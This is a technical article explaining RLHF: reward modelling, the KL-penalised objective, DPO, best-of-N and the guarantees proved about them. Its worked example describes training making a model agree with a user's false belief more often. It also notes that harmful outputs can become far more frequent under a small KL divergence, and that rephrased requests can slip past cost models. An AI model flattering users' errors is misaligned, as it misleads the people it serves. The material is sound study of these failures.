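# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: what it guarantees about a model's behaviour and what it leaves open

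## How does RLHF turn people's choices into a model's behaviour?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers show a person two answers to the same prompt and record which one the person picks. They use many such picks to train a second network, the reward model, to give any answer a score that predicts how people would choose. Then they adjust the language model until its answers score highly. The method suits tasks where a good result is easier to recognise than to define, such as writing a fair summary or a tactful reply. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT in 2022, and it has been a standard part of building chat assistants since.

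In the reinforcement learning step, raters influence the model only through a score computed from their choices. The written instructions they follow may ask for honesty or care, but the model doesn't receive those instructions. RLHF's guarantees about behaviour therefore depend on how choices become scores and how those scores change the model.

### From a pretrained model to a set of comparisons

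A language model begins with pretraining, in which a network processes a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The resulting model continues text rather than answering questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on what developers do after pretraining, gives the example of a model that follows a quiz question with more quiz questions, because that is what usually comes next in its training text. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows a real case in which Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with executive orders, a gambling law and notes on the Gregorian calendar.

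Supervised fine-tuning comes next. People write good answers to a range of prompts, and the network trains on them as it trained on web text, by predicting the next token. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, document this step and the later ones for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors on the strength of a screening test and fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts. In reinforcement learning, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability is a policy, so the fine-tuned model, from which the reinforcement learning starts, is the base policy or reference policy. (Many authors say "base model" for the pretrained network, which is one step further back.)

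Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that training a model to imitate demonstrations does not distinguish an invented fact from an odd choice of synonym, and pushes the model to reproduce even the poor demonstrations. Comparing two answers is also often much easier than writing an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

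Developers collect comparisons: the base policy produces several answers to one prompt, and a rater says which is best. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that in early trials people struggled to give consistent absolute scores when the differences between answers were fine. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so raters had to infer what a stranger wanted. Raters agreed with each other on about 73% of pairs.

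The reward model trains on the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice between them. If one rater picks an answer for its accuracy and another rater picks the same answer for its warmth, the training data is identical.

### From comparisons to a reward

Turning picks into numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. RLHF work usually adopts the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

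P(A beats B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) likens this to chess's Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one will beat the other.

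To build the reward model, developers usually take the fine-tuned language model, remove its final layer and add a new one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network to make the recorded picks as probable as possible, a procedure that statisticians call maximum likelihood. This amounts to minimising the loss

L(r) = − average of log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where y⁺ is the answer the rater picked, y⁻ is the other one, and the average runs over all comparisons. A comparison adds little to the loss when the picked answer already scores well above its rival, and a lot when the scores are the wrong way round. If many raters see the same two answers and 62% pick A, the loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by the logarithm of the odds, log(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5.

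The formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt would not change the predicted picks, so the learned reward ranks answers against each other but does not measure whether any of them is good. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, at the average score of the contractors' own demonstrations. The size of the gap between two rewards reflects how consistently raters choose one answer over the other, which may not match how much the difference matters. For example, a trivial flaw that every rater notices produces a larger gap than a serious error that most raters miss.

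Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict which response a rater will prefer. They split their raters into five groups and trained each model on the choices of four. The models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%. Even a well-fitted model can score in this range, because raters disagree with each other. If they split 62 to 38 on a pair of responses, a perfect reward model still mispredicts 38% of the individual choices.

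### From the reward to behaviour

Developers now train the language model against the reward model. They supply prompts without human labels (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the language model generates answers, and the reward model scores each complete answer. An algorithm then raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. Early systems usually used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much any single update can change the language model. Nobody needs to look at these answers during training, though developers can pause to collect new comparisons and refit the reward model.

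Training on the score alone goes badly. In their experiments on cheerful story continuations, Ziegler and colleagues expected an unconstrained policy to drift into incoherent text, since the reward covered only sentiment. They therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the base policy, and the penalty has stayed in the standard recipe. Writing π for the policy in training and π₀ for the base policy, the objective to maximise is

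J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E is the average over prompts and π's answers to them. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over those same answers. It is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and equals zero when the two policies are identical. The number η is the optimisation pressure. A larger η means a smaller penalty for the same departure from the base policy. Most papers write the penalty coefficient 1/η as β.

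Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where the scores are most likely to be reliable.

The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best possible policy is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( η · r(x, y) ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Call the right-hand side π′. Substituting it into the definition of KL divergence and rearranging gives, for each prompt,

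J(π) = (1/η) · [ log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π′) ]

Z(x) does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so J is highest when π equals π′.

Ideal RLHF reweights the answers that the base policy could already produce. It multiplies each answer's base probability by the exponential of its reward to get the answer's new weight. An answer that the base policy would never give stays at zero however high its reward, while one that it could give keeps some probability even with a middling reward.

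Real training only approaches this solution. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap from the optimum after two million training samples, and longer training largely closed it. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update for one prompt can change the answers to another.

### A worked example

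Suppose a user asking for help with a school talk says, wrongly, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The base policy corrects the error with probability 0.6, agrees with it with probability 0.3, and evades the point with probability 0.1. The learned rewards are 1.0 for correcting, 1.5 for agreeing and 0 for evading. These numbers are invented, but the real method uses the same arithmetic.

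Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rewards mean that 62% of raters choose agreement over correction, since σ(0.5) = 0.62. Raters choose correction over evasion 73% of the time. At η = 1, the ideal solution is as follows.

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | Base probability × exp(reward) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the error | 0.60 | 1.0 | 1.63 | 0.53 |
| Agrees with it | 0.30 | 1.5 | 1.34 | 0.44 |
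| Evades | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The correction is still the most likely answer, but it is now only about 1.2 times as likely as agreement, down from twice as likely. The model now endorses the user's false belief in 44% of cases, up from 30%. This happened even though the reward model reproduced the raters' picks exactly and the policy is the optimum of the objective.

In the same example, the penalty keeps the policy close to the base policy. The average reward rises from 1.05 to 1.19 with a KL divergence of 0.06 nats, giving an objective of 1.12. A policy that always agreed would get the full reward of 1.5, but its KL divergence from the base policy would be 1.20 nats, so its objective would be only 0.30.

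An η of 1 is small by the standards of actual training. Ziegler and colleagues used penalty coefficients of 0.1 and 0.03 in their summarisation runs, with rewards scaled to a variance of 1, so η was 10 and about 33. Values like these would move the three probabilities much further than η = 1 does.

### Two variants: DPO and best-of-N

The exponential formula also works backwards. Solved for the reward, it gives

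r(x, y) = (1/η) · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + (1/η) · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers meet in a comparison. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this to do without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, puts the difference of log ratios straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

L(π) = − average of log σ( (1/η) · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

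Training then uses stored comparisons to raise the probability of the picked answer relative to the rejected one. It needs no scoring network and no newly sampled answers. DPO makes the same assumption as before about how people choose, and its ideal result is the same. With unlimited comparisons of the three answers about the Great Wall, a perfect DPO fit at η = 1 would also give probabilities of 0.53, 0.44 and 0.03.

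Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model but leaves the policy unchanged. For each prompt, the system draws N answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest reward. With N = 2 in the example, the user receives agreement unless both draws are something else, so agreement comes back 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% of the time, more often than after training at η = 1. Researchers long used log N − (N − 1)/N as the exact KL divergence between best-of-N and the base policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound, and that best-of-N can beat the base policy in at most N/(N + 1) of comparisons.

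### Where the method came from

Learning from human ratings is older than large language models. Lambert begins its history with TAMER, a system in which people scored an agent's actions one by one and the scores were used to train a reward model. The modern form dates from 2017, when Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors compared video clips one or two seconds long, and the researchers used a Bradley-Terry model to turn these choices into a reward. The agent trained on that reward, while people judged less than 1% of its activity. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, and it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for that movement by hand.

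In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to pretrained language models, using a version of GPT-2. 5,000 comparisons were enough to train it to write cheerful or vividly descriptive prose. On summarisation, even after 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, yet raters preferred its output to human-written summaries 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. The researchers suspected that some raters were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues responded by supervising raters more closely, with regular feedback and a shared chat room, and collected nearly 65,000 comparisons of summaries. Raters preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate examples. In 2022 Ouyang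 and colleagues applied the method to instructions of all kinds, and their raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT, released later that year, was trained with the same methods but a slightly different way of collecting data.

### Human comparisons in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of training signal. Lambert divides post-training, the work done after pretraining, into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the outcome, such as whether code passes its tests. Reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing that goes into leading models, and much of the growth has come from verifiable rewards. But Liu and colleagues call these rewards a complement to RLHF, because they apply only where a program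 can verify the output and do not directly cover qualities such as tone or safety. Some methods use both signals. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) ranks answers by verified correctness first, then orders the rest with a reward model of the kind developers generally train on human preferences.

Machines also do much of the judging that people once did. According to *What Broke & Why*, the judge in preference tuning is more often a small network trained to predict human preferences than a person. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model chooses between two answers using written principles. In the experiments in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a language model supplies the training reward, and stronger models from three companies grade the result. The paper cautions that both people and language models sometimes judge inconsistently. Developers also use rubrics,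 which are lists of criteria for a good answer. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision where no program can check the work.

It is hard to establish how much weight people's choices carry in a given product. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers still rely heavily on RLHF but disclose little about how they do it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of the more specific company accounts, says the company's reward signals take into account, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its written rules for model behaviour and liked by users. In a system like that, r in the objective is a weighted mixture of signals, and their relative weights shape the result. A person's choice may enter r only through an AI judge trained on earlier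 choices. The exponential solution holds however the score is produced.

### Three links between values and behaviour

The first link is between what people value and what they choose, and their choices may not fully reflect their values. Of the 62% who picked the agreeable answer about the Great Wall, many might say, if asked, that they would rather hear the truth, but a comparison doesn't record that. Choices also depend on the instructions raters receive. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because the researchers said these were what they really cared about.

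The second link is from choices to the learned reward. The comparisons are finite and come from a particular group of people, and the Bradley-Terry formula may not describe how those people choose. The network also has to score answers that no rater read.

The third link leads from the learned reward to behaviour. The reward and η determine the ideal policy exactly, through a formula that applies the exponential to any error in the reward as well as to what the raters got right. Theorists have proved results about the second and third links under stated assumptions, but they mostly take the first for granted by assuming that raters choose in line with what they value.

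## What do the theorems guarantee, and under which assumptions?

Most theorems about RLHF assume that some reward function governs raters' choices and that the reward model could represent this function exactly. They then bound how much of that reward a trained policy misses because the data are finite. Researchers call this function the true reward, even if it includes flattery because raters like it.

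### Estimating the reward

For a single pair of answers, the best-fitting reward gap reproduces the raters' split. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted gap approaches the true gap as comparisons accumulate (consistency). Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves a version of this for a class of reward functions. When the base policy generates the answers, only the true reward minimizes the expected loss, up to an added constant for each prompt.

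For one pair of answers, the fitted gap typically differs from the true gap by about 1/√(n·p·(1 − p)) after n comparisons, where p is the probability that a rater chooses the first answer. For the 62% split in the Great Wall example, a hundred comparisons would leave an error of about 0.2 on a gap of 0.5, and ten thousand would leave 0.02. If 99% of raters chose the same answer, the error after a hundred comparisons would be about 1.0, because only the rare dissenting choices show how large the gap is.

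Raters see most pairs in real datasets only once, so a proof needs some assumption that connects one pair to another. The usual assumption is that the reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a fixed list of d numbers, called features, that describe the prompt x and answer y, and θ holds the weights to estimate. Fitting θ is then a logistic regression on the differences between two answers' features, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain. The features usually come from the language model's final layer, which outputs 4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3.

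Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give the error bound for this setting. Leaving out a small regularisation term, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ that

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²·n) )

where θ̂ is the estimate and θ* the truth. The left-hand side is the root-mean-square error of the predicted reward gaps, taken over the pairs in the dataset. C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The factor γ shrinks as rewards get larger: 1/γ is about 5 if no reward exceeds 1 in size, and about 150 if rewards can reach 5.

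The bound is useful for showing how fast the error falls, since it halves when the number of comparisons quadruples. It is much less useful for estimating a particular model's error. With 4,096 features and 65,000 comparisons, about as many as Stiennon and colleagues collected, √(d/n) is 0.25. Since 1/γ is never below 4, the bound is at least C, on a scale where a reward difference of 1 raises the probability of preferring the higher-scoring response from 50% to 73%. The theorem also applies only to fixed features, whereas developers usually adjust the whole network when they fit a reward model.

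InstructGPT's training broke each ranking of several answers into separate pairs. Zhu and colleagues also prove that the estimate still converges with this shortcut, though fitting the whole ranking at once uses large datasets more efficiently.

### Why a consistent estimate can train a poor policy

The error bound covers the pairs that raters compared, but training then searches for the highest-scoring answer, which may be one that raters rarely saw.

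Suppose raters compare answers A and B ten thousand times, and A usually wins. They compare A with a third answer, C, only once. A is better than C and would win 80% of such comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39. But there is a 20% chance that C wins the single comparison. If it does, maximum likelihood places C as far above A as the model allows, and a policy that always gives the top-scoring answer will give C. The expected loss is 0.2 × 1.39, or 0.28, and another million comparisons of A with B would not reduce it.

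Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can persist at any sample size. They construct a problem with four possible answers in which the policy trained on the plain estimate loses at least 0.1 in expected reward for every sample size n above 1. In the same problem, a pessimistic estimate gives a policy whose loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The pessimistic method considers every θ within the error bound, scores each policy under the θ least favourable to it, and picks the policy with the highest score. In the example with A, B and C, one comparison doesn't rule out that C is far worse than A, so C scores badly. Thousands of comparisons have established that A beats B, so the method chooses A.

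This works only under a coverage condition. The loss of the pessimistic policy is at most the error bound multiplied by

‖ Σ^(−1/2) · (average features of the best answers − v) ‖

where Σ summarises the feature differences that raters compared and v is a reference point, ideally the features of some common answer. The number is small when the dataset contains many comparisons that bear on how the best answers differ from the reference. If C were in fact the best answer, the number would be large and the theorem would guarantee little. No cleverer method can avoid this, because Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows with the same coefficient and matches their result up to a constant. Their upper bound does hold against any comparison policy, so the pessimistic policy does nearly as well as every policy that the data cover well.

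Standard RLHF ignores uncertainty in the reward, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) calls a major caveat. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm can't run directly on a neural network. They suggest that the KL penalty partly accounts for reward uncertainty by keeping the policy near the answers that raters compared.

Chen and colleagues describe a more deliberate version, value-incentivised preference optimisation, which adds a term to the reward model's loss. With a fixed dataset, the term penalises reward functions under which an optimised policy would gain a lot over a chosen calibration policy. When developers can keep collecting comparisons, they reverse the term's sign, so training favours promising answers and raters can test them. For this second setting, the theorem bounds the total shortfall over T rounds by a multiple of √T, so the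 average shortfall per round tends to zero. The multiple includes the factor exp(2R + ηR), where R limits the size of the reward weights. With R = 1 and η = 10, that factor is about 163,000.

### Coverage with a KL penalty

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) later proved in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that the plain estimate is enough under KL-regularised training, which seems to contradict the need for pessimism. The number of comparisons needed for a shortfall of ε grows only as 1/ε, whereas the 1/√n rate above requires a number of order 1/ε².

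The two theorems judge different policies. Zhu and colleagues evaluate one that always gives the top-scoring answer. Wu and colleagues fix η and evaluate the objective J, KL penalty included. Its ideal policy can move only so far from the base policy. If every reward lies between −B and B, the exponential formula implies

e^(−2ηB) ≤ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ≤ e^(2ηB)

The largest value of this ratio for the ideal policy is a common measure of coverage, which *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) calls single-policy concentrability. When the base policy writes the answers that raters compare, the ratio is finite and some coverage is automatic. An answer with base probability 0.01 appears in about 2% of comparisons, so the number of comparisons that include it grows with the dataset.

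But the upper limit on that ratio grows exponentially with η. With B = 1, it is 7.4 at η = 1 and about 485 million at η = 10. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that methods without pessimism need either data that cover every candidate policy or a number of comparisons that can grow exponentially with η. Pessimistic methods need data that cover only the ideal policy, and the number of comparisons they need is polynomial in η. According to *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026), coverage of the ideal policy is necessary and sufficient for the shortfall to shrink as 1/n.

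These results treat a whole answer as one action. In *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, Andrew Liu (2026) studies tasks with several steps and unpredictable consequences, and proves that on some of them every method needs data proportional to the coverage coefficient and to the cube of the effective number of steps. Data from the base policy alone can still suffice without a separate coverage assumption, at least when the penalty is strong enough relative to the length of the task.

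### From training prompts to new prompts

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, ask how well a policy trained on n prompts does on prompts outside the training set. They call their analysis end-to-end because it follows the policy through optimisation, whereas earlier work assumed that training reaches the exact solution. They take the true reward of every answer as given, and linear in fixed features, so their result covers only the step from reward to behaviour and not the learning of a reward from human choices.

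In the simplest case, the features of the answers vary in every direction across the prompts. Then, once n passes a threshold that grows with d, the true θ is the only point in the permitted range where training can settle. Exact recovery is possible because the rewards contain no noise.

Text features rarely fill the whole space, so Li and colleagues assume a weaker condition called feature coverage. It requires the features of any prompt and answer to lie within the span of the directions that training explored, apart from a remainder of at most order 1/n. Under this condition, the trained policy's shortfall in J is at most of order n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. The rate does not depend on the number of features, but the constant grows when training explored some directions only slightly.

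The 1/n rate for the remainder is an assumption. If a prompt is of a kind that never appeared in training, the remainder could stay large however many familiar prompts developers add. Li and colleagues checked the predicted rates in simulations with 24 and 32 features, far fewer than a language model has.

Their bounds for training algorithms are looser. Gradient ascent for T steps adds an error of order T^(−1/4), and the stochastic version, which uses one prompt at a time, adds one of order T^(−1/8). To keep these terms as small as n^(−1/2), T must reach n² and n⁴ respectively. With the roughly 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning step, that is about a billion steps for gradient ascent and about 10¹⁸ for the stochastic version. These are worst-case limits, so training may need far fewer steps, but the theorem doesn't guarantee errors this small for a run of realistic length.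 Li and colleagues warn that relying on the bounds in safety-critical settings could lead people to underestimate alignment errors if the assumption of a linear reward is wrong.

### Finding the best answer

Recovering the ideal policy means getting every answer's probability right. Kang shows that identifying the single best answer can take far less data.

Suppose that in the Great Wall example the fitted reward for agreeing is 1.3 instead of the true 1.5, and the other two rewards are exact. At η = 1, the resulting policy corrects the user 58% of the time and agrees 39% of the time, while the ideal policy does so 53% and 44% of the time. The fitted reward ranks the answers correctly, so more data would improve the probabilities without changing the top answer.

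Kang measures the reward lost by choosing the answer that the fitted model ranks highest. With n comparisons of answers from the base policy, the expected loss is at most

2 · Δ · N · e^(−cn)

where Δ is the largest possible loss, N measures the size of the class of reward functions, and c depends on how easily the data can separate right rewards from wrong ones. The number of comparisons needed for a loss of ε therefore grows as log(1/ε). Halving the tolerated loss takes a fixed number of extra comparisons, whereas the best earlier guarantees for the whole policy require twice as many.

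The exponential rate comes from a margin assumption. For every reward function in the class, the best answer to each prompt must beat all others by at least a fixed amount. Under this assumption, a reward function that picks noticeably worse answers has an expected loss on comparisons at least some fixed γ₀ higher than the true reward's. The chance that random choices hide a gap that large falls exponentially with n. Kang also assumes that the class contains the true reward and is compact, which rules out unbounded rewards.

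The margin condition is hard to satisfy in free text, because an excellent essay and the same essay with one adjective changed may have almost equal rewards. Kang replies that the condition should apply to differences users can reliably notice, which is reasonable for a short list of distinct candidates. Confusing two near-equal answers also does little harm. But the theorem as proved requires the margin between all answers the base policy can give.

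The constant c can be very small too. For pairwise choices with rewards between −1 and 1, it equals γ₀² divided by about 928. If γ₀ is 0.01, it takes about nine million comparisons to shrink the bound by a factor of e. Kang's simulation has six possible answers, and the top answer leads by at least 0.27. Over datasets of up to a thousand comparisons, exponential decay fits the average loss better than decay in proportion to 1/n, with an R² of 0.88 against 0.66. But Kang acknowledges that the simulation falls outside the theorem's conditions, because the fitted class includes a reward that ties every answer.

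The result matters most for systems that use the reward model to choose among finished answers, as best-of-N does. It matters less for a chatbot that samples from its trained policy, because the chatbot's behaviour depends on the whole distribution. In the Great Wall example, the comparisons would quickly establish that agreeing with the user's mistake is the best answer.

### When training improves outcomes

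The theorems so far measure success by the same reward that governs raters' choices. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) asks when higher reward also means better results in deployment. He proves that RLHF does at least as well as the base policy under two conditions. The training reward must equal each answer's acceptability, the probability that the answer is acceptable in deployment. The deployment objective must stay fixed and never fall when acceptability rises.

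The proof follows from the exponential formula, whose factor here increases with an answer's acceptability. At every η, the chance of an answer at least as acceptable as any given threshold rises or stays the same. So does the average of any objective that never decreases as acceptability increases. The proof would also work for a reward that only ranks the answers to each prompt correctly.

The Great Wall rewards fail even that weaker test. Suppose correcting the user has acceptability 1, evading 0.5 and agreeing 0. The base policy's average acceptability is 0.65. Training on the raters' preferences at η = 1 lowers it to about 0.55, even though the learned reward goes up.

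Gans also considers users who weight objectives differently. Some may want more caution and others more directness, so the best answer depends on the user. He proves that a policy trained hard enough on one weighting does worse on average than a system that first observes the user's weighting and then selects the best answer from everything the base policy could produce. This system is an ideal, because no real system can sample every possible answer. At moderate η, or when extra sampling takes a lot of compute, training on one weighting may still be the better choice.

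### What the KL penalty limits

Developers often treat the KL divergence as a measure of how far training has moved a model. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the probability of any set of answers to a prompt can rise or fall by at most √(KL/2). A divergence of 0.08 nats therefore allows a change of at most 20 percentage points.

A rare answer can become thousands of times more common within that limit. Take an output that the base policy gives with probability 0.000001, and raise it to 0.01. The cheapest way is to shrink all other answers in proportion, which costs

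KL = 0.01 · log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 · log(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats

The Great Wall policy at η = 1 had a KL divergence of 0.06 nats. A slightly larger divergence is enough to make the output here ten thousand times as frequent. If a million users sent the prompt, the expected number who received that output would rise from 1 to 10,000. If the output were instructions for making a weapon, that increase would be dangerous despite the small KL divergence.

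The penalty is small because the logarithm of 10,000 is only 9.2 and has a weight of just 1% in the average. The rise also needs only a modest reward advantage, 0.92 at η = 10 if all other answers have equal rewards.

The penalty does not depend on whether an output is good or bad, so it penalizes a rare harmful answer exactly as much as an equally rare brilliant one. It also does not protect against harmful answers that the base policy already gives often.

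The usual objective also averages the divergence over prompts, which permits large changes on a few of them. An average of 0.08 nats can come from 8 nats on one prompt in a hundred and none on the rest. Making an answer certain requires a divergence of −log p, where p is its probability under the base policy, so 8 nats is enough to turn an answer that the base policy gives once in 3,000 attempts into the only answer the trained policy gives.

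Training at a single η produces more divergence on some prompts than on others. When η is small, the divergence on a prompt is roughly η²/2 times the variance of the reward across the base policy's answers. The divergence is therefore largest on prompts where the reward model's scores vary most, whether the variation reflects real differences between answers or errors in the scores. Developers can find these prompts by measuring the divergence on each one, but even if it were low on every prompt, the ten-thousandfold rise described above would still be possible.

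### Safety constraints with a stated confidence

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, attempt a stronger guarantee, a limit on harm that holds with a probability chosen in advance. They train a reward model on labels of which answer is more helpful, and a cost model on separate labels of which answer is more harmful. The cost model gives higher scores to more harmful answers.

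They then split the prompts in two. On the first part, they train the policy to raise the reward while keeping the average cost below a threshold τ, with a margin to spare. On the second part, which played no role in training the policy, the policy answers m prompts and the cost model scores them. From those scores they compute an upper limit on the expected cost:

U = average cost + t · s / √m

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores, and t comes from Student's t-distribution for a chosen failure probability δ. If U is at or below τ, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the developers can fall back on the base policy.

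The theorem guarantees that the probability of the algorithm returning a policy with expected cost above τ is at most δ. Because the test uses fresh prompts, the proof doesn't depend on how well the optimiser worked or on whether the reward is linear. The held-out samples must be independent, and their average must be normally distributed, which is a good approximation for large m. If the costs have known limits, another inequality can replace the normality assumption. The mix of prompts must also be the same in deployment as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues note that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection, which would weaken the guarantee.

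In 30 trials with δ = 0.1 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, every returned policy met the constraint on a large held-out set. If the trials were independent, this would rule out a failure rate above about 10% with 95% confidence, so it only just supports δ = 0.1. Another experiment compared the method with Safe RLHF, an earlier approach that constrains average cost without a final test. Safe RLHF missed the two strictest of five thresholds and the new method met all five, with one run for each.

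The theorem limits only the average cost. If 99% of answers cost −1 and 1% cost +50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a threshold of zero. The theorem also relies on the cost model to measure harm, so any harmful answer scored as harmless passes the test. Chittepu and colleagues fit the cost model with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, which does not fix the zero point, so a cost of zero may not separate safe answers from unsafe ones.

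### The guarantees side by side

All the guarantees below concern a learned or assumed reward or cost, usually its average. None of them proves that this reward is the right one. Gans assumes that it is, and the other theorems do not need that assumption.

| Guarantee | Main assumptions | Quantity it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Error in reward gaps falls as √(d/n) (Zhu and colleagues) | Bradley-Terry choices; linear reward with fixed features | Reward gaps on the kinds of pair that raters compared |
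| Pessimistic policy's loss falls as √(d/n) (Zhu and colleagues) | As above, and comparisons cover the best answers | Expected assumed reward |
| Plain estimate's shortfall falls as 1/n (Wu and colleagues) | Fixed η; data cover the ideal policy; constants can grow exponentially with η | Expected assumed reward minus the KL penalty |
| Shortfall on new prompts falls as n^(−1/2), with n counting prompts (Li and colleagues) | True linear reward given; training explores nearly all relevant features | Expected assumed reward minus the KL penalty |
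| Loss from picking the top-scoring answer falls exponentially (Kang) | True reward lies in a compact class; the best answer leads by a fixed margin | Assumed reward of one selected answer |
| Outcomes are no worse than under the base policy (Gans) | Reward equals acceptability; deployment objective is fixed and never falls as acceptability rises | Expected value of the deployment objective |
| Cost exceeds the threshold with probability at most δ (Chittepu and colleagues) | Independent test prompts; near-normal average; same mix of prompts in deployment | Expected learned cost |

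## What do comparisons fail to reveal about what people want?

The theorems above mostly bound errors that come from finite data, but some errors remain even with unlimited data. Several reward functions may predict the same choices equally well, and where people disagree, no single function describes what all of them want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the reward that RLHF learns "partially identified", economists' term for a quantity that data can narrow down but cannot determine exactly.

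### Rewards that predict the same choices

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which changes to a reward would go undetected even with unlimited data. It studies tasks with several steps, such as steering a robot, in which every step earns a reward and a rater compares whole sequences of steps. Ambiguity about the reward is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same best policy. Each change must therefore be checked for whether it alters the rater's choices and whether it alters the best policy.

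Potential shaping passes both checks. It gives each situation s a number Φ(s) and adds γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a full sequence, the added terms cancel except for the Φ of the starting situation. If all starting situations have the same Φ, every sequence's total shifts by the same amount, and neither the choices nor the best policy changes. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt is the one-step version.

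Doubling every reward has the same effect on RLHF's trained policy as doubling the optimisation pressure, because that policy depends on η times the reward. Yet raters who always choose the sequence with the higher total would make the same choices as before, and the best policy would stay the same. Under the Bradley-Terry model, doubling the reward would make raters pick the better answer more often. But those frequencies depend on utility multiplied by rater sharpness β, so strong feelings and careful labelling can produce the same data.

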